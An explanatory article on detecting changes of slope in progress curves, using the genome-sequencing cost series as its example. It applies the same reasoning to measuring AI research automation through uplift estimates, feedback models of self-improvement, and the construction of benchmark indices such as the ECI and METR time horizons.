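# Detecting changes of slope in scientific progress curves as evidence of automation

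## What a change of slope is, and why people look for one

A change of slope in a progress curve is a lasting shift in the rate of improvement shown by a dated series of measurements from some field of science or technology. People who study artificial intelligence (AI) are interested in these changes because, if machines begin to do a large share of research, research should go faster, and the line that tracks its output should get steeper. But records of research output are noisy and often short, and lines steepen for many reasons besides automation.

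The cost of sequencing a human genome is a good first example because its curve has a very large break whose cause is known.

### The cost of a genome

Sequencing means reading the chemical letters, or bases, that make up a stretch of DNA. A human genome has about three billion of them. The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), a US government funder, has collected cost reports since 2001 from the sequencing centres it pays for. In September 2001 it put the cost of sequencing one genome at $95.3 million. By October 2007 its estimate had fallen to $7.1 million, and four years later, in October 2011, it was $7,743.

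The figures up to October 2007 come from machines that use Sanger's method, which reads fragments of 500 to 600 bases. From January 2008 they come from "second-generation" machines, which read much shorter fragments (75 to 150 bases on the models that soon dominated) but read a great many at once. NHGRI dates the break to January 2008 and attributes it to this switch.

Dated figures like these form a progress series. The slope is the gain per unit of time, and it means little without its scale. The cost of a genome fell by about $14.5 million a year between 2001 and 2007, but by only about $0.8 million a year between January 2008 and October 2011, so a plain dollar scale wrongly shows progress slowing dramatically in 2008. A logarithmic scale gives equal distances to equal ratios, so the step from $10 million to $1 million takes up as much room as the step from $10,000 to $1,000. A cost that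 falls by the same percentage every year then makes a straight line, and a steeper line means a larger percentage fall. NHGRI draws its graphs this way.

For a series on a logarithmic scale the usual way to give the slope is the doubling time, or, for a cost, the halving time:

halving time = elapsed time × log 2 ÷ log (first cost ÷ last cost)

Between September 2001 and October 2007 (73 months), the cost fell by a factor of 13.3, which is 3.7 halvings, or one every 19.5 months. Between January 2008 and October 2011 (45 months), it fell by a factor of 396, which is 8.6 halvings, or one every 5.2 months. The breakpoint is the date at which a fitted line changes slope, here around the start of 2008. The slope ratio is the slope after the breakpoint divided by the slope before it. A shorter halving time means a steeper slope, so the ratio here is 19.5 ÷ 5.2, or about 3.7. By this measure, progress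 was nearly four times as fast after the breakpoint as before it.

If the old rate had continued from October 2007, sequencing a genome would have cost about $1.3 million in October 2011, some 170 times what NHGRI recorded. A projection like this is the simplest form of a counterfactual, the course that the series would have taken without the cause under study. It depends entirely on the assumption that the old line would have stayed straight.

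### Breaks, jumps, bends and noise

The later part of the same curve shows most of the other shapes that an analyst has to tell apart. *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, Wetterstrand and LoTempio's history of how the institute gathered and used these figures, gives the full table of costs, from which the halving times below are calculated.

| Period | Cost at start | Cost at end | Halving time |
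|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95,263,072 | $7,147,571 | 19.5 months |
| January 2008 to October 2011 | $3,063,820 | $7,743 | 5.2 months |
| October 2011 to April 2015 | $7,743 | $4,211 | about 48 months |
| April to July 2015 | $4,211 | $1,363 | single drop |

The last row is a level jump, a one-off gain after which the old rate resumes. In 2015 Illumina's HiSeq X Ten system reached the centres. According to Wetterstrand and LoTempio, the chemistry stayed largely the same and the gain came from running many instruments in parallel. The cost fell to a third within one quarter, and then slow progress resumed. Sequencing a million bases cost 1.5 cents in July 2015 and still cost 1.5 cents in November 2018. Someone who drew a line from early 2015 to the end of that year would have found a steep slope and badly overestimated how far the cost would fall in 2016. A jump differs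 from a slope change in what happens afterwards, so nobody can tell which one has occurred at the time.

A progress curve can also bend upward smoothly, as when a doubling time shortens from 24 months to 23, then to 22, and so on. On a logarithmic scale, the line steepens continuously without a break. An analyst who fits two straight lines to such a series will still get a breakpoint, but nothing in particular will have happened on that date. This matters for detecting automation, which may well spread through a field gradually.

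The slope also changed within the fast period after 2008, this time as the decline in cost slowed. The cost fell by a factor of 13 in the year from January 2008, by a factor of 5 in the next year, by factors of between 2 and 3 in each of the two years after that, and by a factor of only 1.35 in the year from January 2012. The halving time of 5.2 months is an average over a period in which the decline kept slowing, so the slope ratio depends on where the series ends. Ending it in January 2010 gives a ratio of about 4.9, while extending the second line to January 2015 gives about 2.2. Both ratios are correct for their periods, but they reflect the choice of end date as well as the effect of the new machines.

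Muir, Li and colleagues (2016) offer a reason for this shape in *The real cost of sequencing*. A single technology tends to follow an S-curve, improving slowly during development, quickly as production expands, and slowly again as it nears its limits. A long exponential trend is then often a succession of such curves. They treat the departure of 2008 as a new "cost-scaling regime", but their account of S-curves suggests that gains under any such regime will eventually slow.

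Progress curves also contain noise, the scatter of single measurements around the underlying trend. The recorded cost of sequencing a genome rose 17 percent between July and October 2014, then fell 31 percent over the following quarter. Some movement between reports is expected, because each figure is an average over a short period in which the centres ran a changing mix of projects on several kinds of machine. The swing presumably does not mean that sequencing got worse and then better.

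Noise and short-lived spurts can look much like a break. Between October 2003 and April 2004, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from $40.2 million to $20.4 million, close to the pace that second-generation machines later brought. An analyst in the spring of 2004 could have mistaken this for a break. But over the next three and a half years the cost halved only about every 28 months, slower than before the spurt, and the episode is hard to see on the whole curve. During the period that began in 2004, NHGRI also narrowed the costs it counted from "fully loaded" figures to "production" costs alone, which may have played a part. The break of 2008 is convincing because it was large and lasted for years. Most of the series that people now examine for signs of automation have fewer points, and the suspected changes are smaller.

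### Why look for automation in a curve

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. It defines automation as the use of AI to carry out parts of that process. This is narrower than the ordinary sense of the word, which would include a sequencing machine's work in a laboratory. The definition also works for other sciences. The degree of automation can range from a researcher using an AI system to suggest hypotheses to teams of AI systems doing all of the research. The important point on a progress curve is where AI does enough of the work to change the pace.

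Chan and colleagues cite Alphabet's figure that AI generates half of the new code at Google as a reason to take the prospect seriously. Automation of AI research attracts the most attention because AI that speeds up the making of better AI may produce self-reinforcing gains. Chan and colleagues consider at least some speed-up plausible, though they note that the empirical evidence for the stronger scenarios is limited, and that shortages of computing power and the difficulty of fitting new tools into real work could both reduce it. They are partly concerned about what would not speed up. Governments and other institutions already take years to understand a new technology and respond to it. Safety research may be harder to accelerate than capabilities research, since its results are harder to measure. Researchers who have to check the work of AI systems may also have more to check and less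 time to check it. An early sign that the pace had changed would be useful to all of these people, and Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, now refers to the rate of progress in its safety assessments.

The most direct way to find out whether AI does the research would be to look inside the laboratories. Chan and colleagues propose recording how researchers divide their time, how many of them a company employs, how it splits its computing power between activities, and what share of its research budget goes to computing. Much of this information is commercially sensitive, and they suggest reporting some of it confidentially to governments. They write that outsiders mostly have scores on capability benchmarks instead, which are standard sets of test tasks for AI systems, and that it is unclear how far a gain on a benchmark carries over into productivity at work.

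*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) records that Anthropic has published figures on its contributors' productivity and the role of AI in its development work, and that OpenAI has published similar figures, including how fast it runs experiments and how often its AI agents need human intervention. These figures are in one way better than any progress curve, because they describe the research process itself. But each company chooses what to measure and release, and outsiders can't easily repeat the measurements. Anyone can recompute a public series of results, and it often reaches back to before the change under study, but it doesn't directly show who or what did the work.

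### Detecting a change and explaining it

An analyst therefore has to establish whether the slope changed and, if it did, whether automation changed it. The first step requires the series and a statistical method for testing whether a line with a bend fits the data better than a line with a single slope, by more than noise would explain. The second requires knowing what else was happening at the time, because more money, more staff, a new instrument or a new way of counting could produce the same bend.

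The first question is easy to answer for the genome curve. The second also has a good answer, but almost all the evidence for it comes from outside the cost figures. NHGRI knows which machines produced the data for each quarter. Higher spending on sequencing by the institute cannot explain the change, because the centres' budget fell from about $133 million in 2006 to $123 million in 2008 and $111 million in 2009, according to Wetterstrand and LoTempio. But from 2004 NHGRI also awarded grants to develop new sequencing technology, aiming to cut the cost of a genome to $100,000 in five years, and the recorded cost fell below that figure between July and October 2009. A full explanation therefore has to include these grants as well as the machines.

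The counting method also changed at the break. Sequencers read each base several times to catch errors and fit the fragments together. This repetition is called coverage, and short fragments need more of it. According to NHGRI's technical notes, *Cost Categories*, its genome costs assume sixfold coverage for Sanger machines, tenfold for an early second-generation type and thirtyfold for the types that followed. Between October 2007 and April 2008 the cost of a million raw bases fell 26-fold, but because the newer machines needed more coverage, the cost of a genome fell only 5-fold. Both series come from the same reports by the same centres. The date of the break also depends partly on how NHGRI kept its accounts. The centres were already reporting in 2005 on which machines they had running, and NHGRI often gathered data on new models before they went into production, but it left second-generation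 machines out of the cost curve until 2008.

A straight line does not settle the second question either. Muir and colleagues give the example of computer hard drives, whose storage density roughly doubled every year for about 25 years. Five storage technologies produced that trend in succession, each taking over as the last approached its limits. A test for a change of slope would have found little, although the line would have flattened without the later technologies. Automation could likewise keep an old trend going in a field without changing its slope.

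## How large a bend automation should produce

The break in the genome curve is easy to see because progress became nearly four times as fast. Automation may well produce a smaller bend. An analyst needs a rough idea of its size beforehand, because a series that would clearly show a slope ratio of 4 may be too noisy to show one of 1.3. The size of the bend depends on uplift, the factor by which AI assistance multiplies researchers' output, and on how strongly the pace of progress responds to that output.

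### From uplift to pace

Economists describe such a response with a production function, a formula that gives output in terms of inputs. A simple one for AI research has two inputs, labour and computing power (compute), which researchers need both to run experiments and to train the finished models:

pace of progress = constant × labour^e × compute^c

The exponent e is the elasticity of progress to research labour, so when labour grows by 1 percent, the pace grows by about e percent. If AI assistance makes every researcher u times as productive while compute stays the same, the pace rises by a factor of u^e. With e at 0.5, for example, productivity must quadruple for the pace to double.

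Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, contains no value for e, but a reader can work one out. Anthropic had asked technical staff how much more productive the model made them than they would be with no AI at all, and the geometric mean of their answers was around 4x. It also estimated that doubling overall progress in this way would take an uplift roughly ten times larger. If e is the same at every level of uplift, then:

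40^e = 2, so e = log 2 ÷ log 40 ≈ 0.19

4^0.19 ≈ 1.3

The reported uplift would therefore make progress about 1.3 times as fast. This figure is derived from Anthropic's two statements, but Anthropic itself commits only to a multiplier below 2.

The vagueness of "roughly ten times" has little effect on the estimate. If doubling progress took an uplift of 20x, the same calculation would give 1.4x progress at 4x uplift, and if it took 80x, 1.25x. The assumption of a constant e matters more. Compute may become scarcer relative to labour as uplift grows, so that each further increase helps less. The first fourfold increase would then account for more of the doubling, and 1.3 would be too low.

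The meaning of the 4x is also unclear. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a commentary from an AI safety group, separates several meanings. One is serial labour acceleration, the factor by which employees without AI would have to speed up in everything they do for the company to be as well off as it is with AI. Another is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. That number is usually larger, because people with AI take on many tasks they would otherwise have skipped. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, surveyed AI users and tried to avoid this ambiguity by asking separately about the value and speed of their work. The u in the formula should be serial labour acceleration, which Redwood Research puts at only about 1.55x for Anthropic, with low confidence.

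Redwood Research also disputes the elasticity. It models algorithmic progress as labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, and attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one third to larger training runs, which faster researchers do not affect. A 4x uplift then gives:

(2/3 × 4^0.55) + 1/3 ≈ 1.75

It also treats labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 as somewhat plausible. The table shows how much the exponent matters, and its results for 0.3 and 0.7 come from the same formula.

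| Assumption | Progress at 4x uplift | Uplift needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's statement, constant e | 1.3x | 40x |
| Redwood Research, exponent 0.3 | 1.3x | 21x |
| Redwood Research, exponent 0.55 | 1.75x | 5.3x |
| Redwood Research, exponent 0.7 | 2.1x | 3.7x |

Anthropic's implied elasticity is thus near the bottom of the range that Redwood Research finds plausible. The two disagree much less about the size of the bend, because Redwood Research pairs a higher elasticity with a lower uplift. Its central formula converts a 1.55x uplift into about 1.2x progress. On either view, an analyst in the spring of 2026 should have looked for a slope perhaps 20 or 30 percent steeper than it would have been without AI help.

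### Bottlenecks

The formula above lets labour make up for a shortage of compute, at least partly. If the parts of a process cannot replace one another, the slow ones hold back the whole. Suppose that AI makes a share s of the work instantaneous and leaves the rest as it was. The work then takes 1 − s of the old time, so:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − s)

Making half the work instantaneous doubles the speed, and making 90 percent of it instantaneous gives a tenfold speed-up. If AI instead makes a share s of the work v times as fast, the overall speed-up is 1 ÷ (1 − s + s/v). This formula also provides a check on the derivation from Anthropic's figures. If 40x uplift doubles progress, s must be about 0.51, and 4x uplift then makes progress 1.6 times as fast. Anthropic's statement therefore supports a speed-up of either 1.3 or 1.6 times, depending on the model.

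The ceiling can be misleading because people change what they do when part of their work gets faster. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in his own name, starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding. If they needed code and everything else in fixed proportions, even infinitely fast coding could only double the output of both, so code output could not have risen eightfold. Either researchers have found uses for much more code than before, or a line of code is worth less than it used to be.

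Kwa's simplest model is based on the first view and gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8x, which is above the supposed ceiling of 2. His more general model includes an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily code can replace other work. When the elasticity is zero, code and other work are used in fixed proportions and the ceiling is 2. The ceiling rises to 4 at an elasticity of one half, and there is no ceiling at one or above. He concedes that AI-written code may be wordier or less useful than earlier code, and settles on an uplift of about 2.5x. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

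The formula overstates the speed-up when an analyst sets s to the share of output that AI produces. An AI system that writes 90 percent of the code has not removed 90 percent of the time spent on it, because someone still has to specify and check the work. Near full automation, the result is also too sensitive to s to be useful. Raising s from 95 to 99 percent raises the speed-up from 20 times to 100 times, and nobody can measure s that finely.

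Those who expect a small bend see compute as the main bottleneck. Having more ideas per researcher helps little if there isn't enough compute to test them. Anthropic says its 4x uplift does not mean 4x progress partly because researchers have to test promising ideas at scale before relying on them. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10 percent for final training runs.

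In a variant of Redwood Research's formula, labour and compute are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of one half. If compute stays fixed, 4x uplift then makes overall progress about 1.5 times as fast, and unlimited uplift makes it only 1.8 times as fast. Redwood Research thinks the two inputs substitute more easily than this, at least for uplifts below about 30x. Evidence on how easily they substitute is thin. Cunningham and colleagues describe one attempt to estimate it from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, and call the findings inconclusive.

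A related argument is that better algorithms need more compute before they help. Cunningham and colleagues cite findings that algorithmic progress has been faster for large training runs than for small ones. They illustrate the extreme case with the formula capability = min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, further improvements to algorithms do nothing until T grows. But they point out that companies may have developed algorithms suited to large runs because their compute was growing. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for methods that made better use of small runs.

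### When progress feeds on itself

All these calculations take uplift as given. But better AI should give more uplift, which should produce better AI sooner. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop could keep progress accelerating with no growth in staff, compute or any other outside input. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1:

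return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute it takes to train a model to a given level. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple every year, which makes the ratio 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that the research group Epoch AI estimates from results on many benchmarks. They put the response of ECI to efficiency at 6.5, so a 1 percent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points. The product then exceeds 1 if one more ECI point raises research effort by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent.

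Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is 9 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not conclusively shown any uplift. Spreading a rise in uplift from 1x to 4x over those 16 points gives about 9 percent a point, which makes the product of the three quantities 0.56. The researchers conclude that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining, though they think each point is now worth more than it used to be.

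The 9 percent is the weakest number in the calculation. They write that they have "almost no evidence" for this parameter. The 4x comes from Anthropic's staff survey about Mythos Preview, a different model from the one that supplies the 16 points, and they expect the 4x to be too high. The survey also measures human productivity, and labour is only part of research effort. With Redwood Research's exponent of 0.55 for labour, the estimate falls to about 5 percent.

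The return to research is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress from 3x to 10x a year. If efficiency grew tenfold a year while research effort tripled, the threshold would fall from 15 percent to about 7 percent, and their estimate of 9 percent would exceed it. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this out because they do not know what share of total spending it represents.

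Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, look further ahead, to a time when AI does all of the research. In their model, software quality A grows according to:

growth of A per unit of time = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Here E is effective research labour, λ measures how much extra labour speeds up the work, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. They assume that under full automation E rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of A then keeps increasing if r = λ ÷ β is greater than 1. r is the same as the return to research in the other paper. Assuming full automation amounts to setting the product of the other two quantities to 1, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' figures give 0.56 for today.

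The values of r come from an earlier study of three subfields of AI research, which gave central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. The underlying parameters average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With these averages, if software efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, each later doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. The pace of progress doubles after nine or ten months and is ten times as fast after about 17. A bend like that would be easy to see, though it would have no single breakpoint.

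Two of the three estimates have 90 percent intervals that extend well below 1, one of them down to 0.38, so the data do not rule out an acceleration that fades. Chan and colleagues acknowledge several problems with the estimates. The earlier study measures labour by counting the people who published in each subfield. Its data cover years in which compute grew along with software, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from compute, which would make r too high. Most such estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make r too low. Researchers have tested this kind of model mainly on growth of a few percent a year.

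In August 2025, forecasters thought a large bend was possible but unlikely. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* surveyed eight AI forecasting experts and ten "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting contests, on the chance that progress would triple in speed for some two-year period before 2029. The median estimate was 20 percent among the experts and 8 percent among the superforecasters. Progress was measured in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. The sample was very small, and both groups answered before most of the uplift that Anthropic's staff now report.

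### The shape to look for

Without such a feedback, uplift is likely to grow over many months, so the curve should bend without a kink. According to Kwa, code output per Anthropic contributor was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. His simplest model turns these into uplifts of about 1.6x, 2.4x and 2.8x. With an elasticity e of 0.19, the pace of research would be 1.09, 1.18 and 1.22 times its value without AI. Noise could easily hide steps of this size between one model and the next. AI may also have helped with research in the earlier part of a series. If uplift averaged 2x before the breakpoint and 4x after it, the same elasticity gives a slope ratio of only 1.14.

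The gains also reach the curve late, because developers build each model with help from its predecessors. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, so any help it gave could show only in the scores of later models. Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more. While uplift is growing, the slope therefore understates current uplift. In the example above, with a delay of two quarters, a model from the second quarter of 2026 would reflect a pace of 1.09, when the laboratory was already working at 1.22. Anthropic used this lag as one of several reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled its rate of progress. Redwood Research objects that if weaker models had already visibly accelerated progress, stronger ones should be expected to accelerate it more.

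Some bends may not last. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" if AI helps with only some of the algorithms that go into a model. Suppose training consists of two processes, each using some of the compute, and AI improves only one of them. Progress is quick at first, but the gains stop as that process's compute use approaches zero, because the other process then accounts for nearly all of the total. A process that already runs at half its maximum efficiency can improve only twofold in any case. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements early, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on human labour produced gains for longer.

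If ideas keep getting harder to find, a constant uplift produces only a temporary bend. In the equation above, the growth rate of A falls as A rises unless effort grows to compensate. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency is tripling every year with β at 1.01, and a new AI tool suddenly makes research 1.3 times as fast. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so if the tool never improves, progress after a year is only about 8 percent faster than before the tool. The series ends up parallel to its old path and roughly three months ahead of it, so the tool's lasting effect is a jump in level. The slope would stay steeper only if the uplift kept growing.

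For the same reason, automation can leave no bend. With a return to research of 1, effort has to triple every year for efficiency to keep tripling. Suppose a company can no longer find enough people and chips for that, and its effort without AI only doubles each year. If AI assistance multiplies that effort by a further 1.5 each year, the total still triples and the line stays straight. After three years, AI would be multiplying the company's research effort by more than three, but the change would be visible only in its records of staff, compute and AI use.

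## Building a series whose slope can be trusted

A 20 or 30 percent change in slope is small enough that the way an analyst builds the series can create or hide it. An error that affects every point equally does little harm, because it shifts the whole line without tilting it. The dangerous errors grow or shrink along the series, and they can come from the scale, the tests behind the scores, the choice of which results to keep, and later revisions.

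Two series of AI results, the ECI and METR's time horizon, illustrate most of these problems. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. It measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete.

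### Choosing the scale

On a linear scale, the genome cost curve wrongly seemed to slow down in 2008, and a steady exponential wrongly seems to speed up. For example, a time horizon that starts at 4 minutes and doubles every six months gains 60 minutes in the first two years and 960 in the next two. The second slope is 16 times the first here, but the two are equal on a logarithmic scale. Anyone who fits a broken line to the linear values will find an acceleration, and a longer series will give a larger one.

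Real figures produce the same effect. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR estimated 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, the leading model two months earlier. On a linear axis, progress in those two months would appear as large as in the whole history of AI before them.

Analysts usually choose a scale on which the early data form a straight line, then keep it, so that a later bend means progress has departed from its earlier pattern. METR fitted three curves to data from models released between early 2019 and March 2025: a straight line, an exponential, and a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. The exponential fitted much better than the other two, so METR draws its trend on a logarithmic axis. Some scale will straighten almost any rising curve, so an analyst who picks one after seeing the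 whole series can remove a real bend or create a false one. The convention also requires enough early data to establish the straight line, and METR's trend has only three models from before 2023.

Equal steps along a straight early line may not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks to estimate how the difficulty of a task for AI rises with the time it takes a human. The relation is close to linear on a logarithmic time scale except between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly rises. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. If ability grew steadily, the time horizon would rise quickly through the easy range and then more slowly. By METR's estimates, the best models crossed most of that range between March 2023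 and December 2024. Measured by difficulty, progress in that period would look slower than on METR's chart, and progress since then would look faster by comparison.

A more basic objection is that AI capability has no natural scale. Test results can show that one model is better than another, but the size of the gap depends on the formula that turns results into an index. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the ECI scale as linear, so that a gain of 10 points should be equally "impressive" anywhere on it, but adds that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points went with roughly one doubling of the time horizon. Progress that is linear in ECI points is therefore exponential in hours, and the test results don't establish either scale as the correct one.

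This objection is stronger against gradual bends than against sharp ones. A smooth change of scale can straighten a gentle curve, but it cannot remove a sudden kink. Only a scale with a kink at the same level of capability could do that. Such a coincidence would be odd unless something about the measurements changed at that level, which often happens in an index made from many tests.

### Joining tests that saturate

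A single benchmark covers a narrow range of ability. Weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones near 100 percent, so its curve flattens at the top even if progress continues at the same pace. To get a longer series, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined many benchmarks with the model that underlies the ECI:

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

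The function σ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. An AI model's capability is its ECI score, and a benchmark's difficulty is a number on the same scale. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. The benchmark's slope (unrelated to the slope of a trend over time) sets how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, so a model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20 to 80 percent. The same gain takes 13 points on the puzzles of ARC-AGI, where the slope is 0.21.

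Models that have taken both old and new benchmarks make it possible to put the benchmarks on one scale. For example, suppose an old benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Model A scores 73 percent on it, which puts its capability at 1, and model B scores 88 percent, which puts it at 2. B also scores 27 percent on a new benchmark with the same slope, so the new benchmark's difficulty must be 3. Model C takes only the new benchmark and scores 73 percent, which puts it at 4. A and C can now be compared although they took no benchmark in common. But if B had been lucky on the old benchmark and scored 92 percent, the new benchmark and model C would both have been placed 0.44 higher. An error in linking two benchmarks shifts everything above the link on the scale, and this shift looks like a level jump.

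In practice the fitting program estimates all the numbers at once, so it draws on many models to link the tests. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, because such models do little to link the tests.

The equation does not fix the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty does not change the expected scores, and neither does doubling them all while halving every benchmark's slope. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because these two scores are fixed, they have no margin of error, and the uncertainty of every other score is relative to them. A different pair of anchors would change the number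 of points gained per year but not the slope ratio, because it would multiply the slopes of both parts of the line by the same factor.

Uncertainty is greatest at the frontier. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, going from 50 to 51 percent corresponds to 0.2 ECI points, while going from 97 to 98 percent corresponds to 2 points. Epoch AI's formula partly offsets this by assuming that scores scatter less near the ceiling, but a capability estimate based on a score of 97.5 percent is still about three times less precise than one based on a score of 50 percent. Mistakes in a benchmark's answer key add to the uncertainty by putting the real ceiling below 100 percent. Once models reach that ceiling, further improvement no longer raises their scores.

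Harder benchmarks are the remedy, but the difficulty of new ones is poorly measured. When hardly any model does well on a test, most scores lie on the flat lower end of the curve, where they provide little information about the test's difficulty. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks. Scores from stronger models later correct the estimate, which can also change the ECI scores of models that Epoch AI had already rated, even if nobody has retested them. The newest ECI scores are the most subject to these revisions, and they also determine whether the slope appears to have changed recently. Epoch AI rates a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 10 and 90 percent, so a real shortage of hard tests would leave some frontier models unrated.

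The S-curve is an assumption too. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 percent, and it predicted scores about equally well, so the data do not show which shape is right. The choice affects the measured size of gains. A rise from 50 to 73 percent represents the same progress as a rise from 73 to 88 percent under the S-curve, but about 1.5 times as much under the straight line.

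The measured slope also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random a hundred times and found average rates of progress between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year, with a median of 0.54. This supports the general picture of steady gains, but the range is wide compared with a 20 or 30 percent change in slope, and an average over the whole period can't show whether the rate changed. They also checked whether developers had inflated the scores by training for well-known tests. Models scored 0.12 units higher on benchmarks whose results developers publish than on others, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

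A subtler problem is that a single number summarises several abilities. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, than its overall score predicted, while Claude models did worse than predicted on a test of recognising places in images. If the benchmarks added to an index are mostly about coding while developers are concentrating on coding, the index will increasingly reflect the ability that is improving fastest.

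### Two indices, one possible artefact

It would be reassuring if two separately built indices bent at the same time. But METR obtains its time horizons from almost the same equation:

chance of success = σ(steepness × (log of horizon − log of task length))

In METR's formula, the logarithm of the horizon represents capability and the logarithm of task length represents difficulty. METR's tasks come from several collections, ranging from very short software actions to long programming and research tasks. If the longer tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than the short ones do, steady progress would seem to speed up as models moved from one collection to the next. METR's formula cannot account for this difference, because it has one steepness for each AI model and none for each task. The ECI formula gives every benchmark its own slope and should account for more of the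 difference, but only if the S-curve is the right shape for all the benchmarks.

The timing makes this kind of artefact hard to dismiss. Of the 39 benchmarks that Ho and colleagues list, 22 came out in April 2024 or later, and their fit puts a break in AI progress in that same month. Many of the new tests require long chains of reasoning, and models trained to reason step by step arrived a few months later. An artefact could change the slope of both indices at once, but this is only a possibility, since the models themselves changed in the same period and researchers have run many older models on the newer tests. Even so, agreement between the ECI and the time horizon is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated measurements. A series built from one unchanged set of tasks, with enough easy and hard ones to cover the whole period, would be a better check than a third index of the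 same type.

### Keeping only the records

Most charts of AI progress show a frontier series, which keeps only models that beat all earlier ones. This removes small and cheap models that their makers never meant to be the best. It also makes the series a running maximum, which rises with the number of attempts.

Suppose the underlying trend has a constant slope and releases are normally distributed around it with standard deviation s. On average, a single release lies on the trend, the best of two lies 0.56s above it, the best of four 1.03s, and the best of eight 1.42s. If developers go from two releases a year to four and then to eight, the frontier rises further above the trend even though nobody is making faster progress.

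Suppose the trend rises 10 points a year and s is 3 points. Ignoring the rise of the trend within each year, the year's best model lies 1.7 points above the trend in the first year, 3.1 in the second and 4.3 in the third. The frontier therefore rises 11.4 points and then 11.2, about 12 to 14 percent too fast. This excess is about half the bend that automation might have produced by early 2026. If the number of releases then stays at eight, the slope returns to 10 points a year.

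The scatter includes measurement error as well as real differences between models. When a test suite runs out of hard tasks and its errors grow, records become more extreme. With four releases a year, a rise in s from 3 to 5 points would lift the frontier by another 2 points. Testing the same model at several settings also raises records. Ho and colleagues kept each model's best result, so a model tested at five levels of effort has more chances at a high score than one tested at a single level.

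A lucky record can also hide progress. If one model scores 6 points above a trend that rises 10 points a year, ordinary models need about seven months to catch up. Until then the frontier is flat, and an analyst may see a slowdown followed by a recovery.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) deals with these problems by preparing the same data in four ways.

| Preparation | Points in the series | What it corrects |
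|---|---|---|
| State of the art on release | Every model that beat all earlier releases | Weak models no longer pull the line down |
| Named releases | Main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Minor variants no longer provide extra chances of a record |
| Daily maximum | The best score so far, for every day | Months with many records no longer get extra weight |
| Daily interpolation | A straight line from each record to the next, with a value for every day | More frequent releases no longer look like faster progress |

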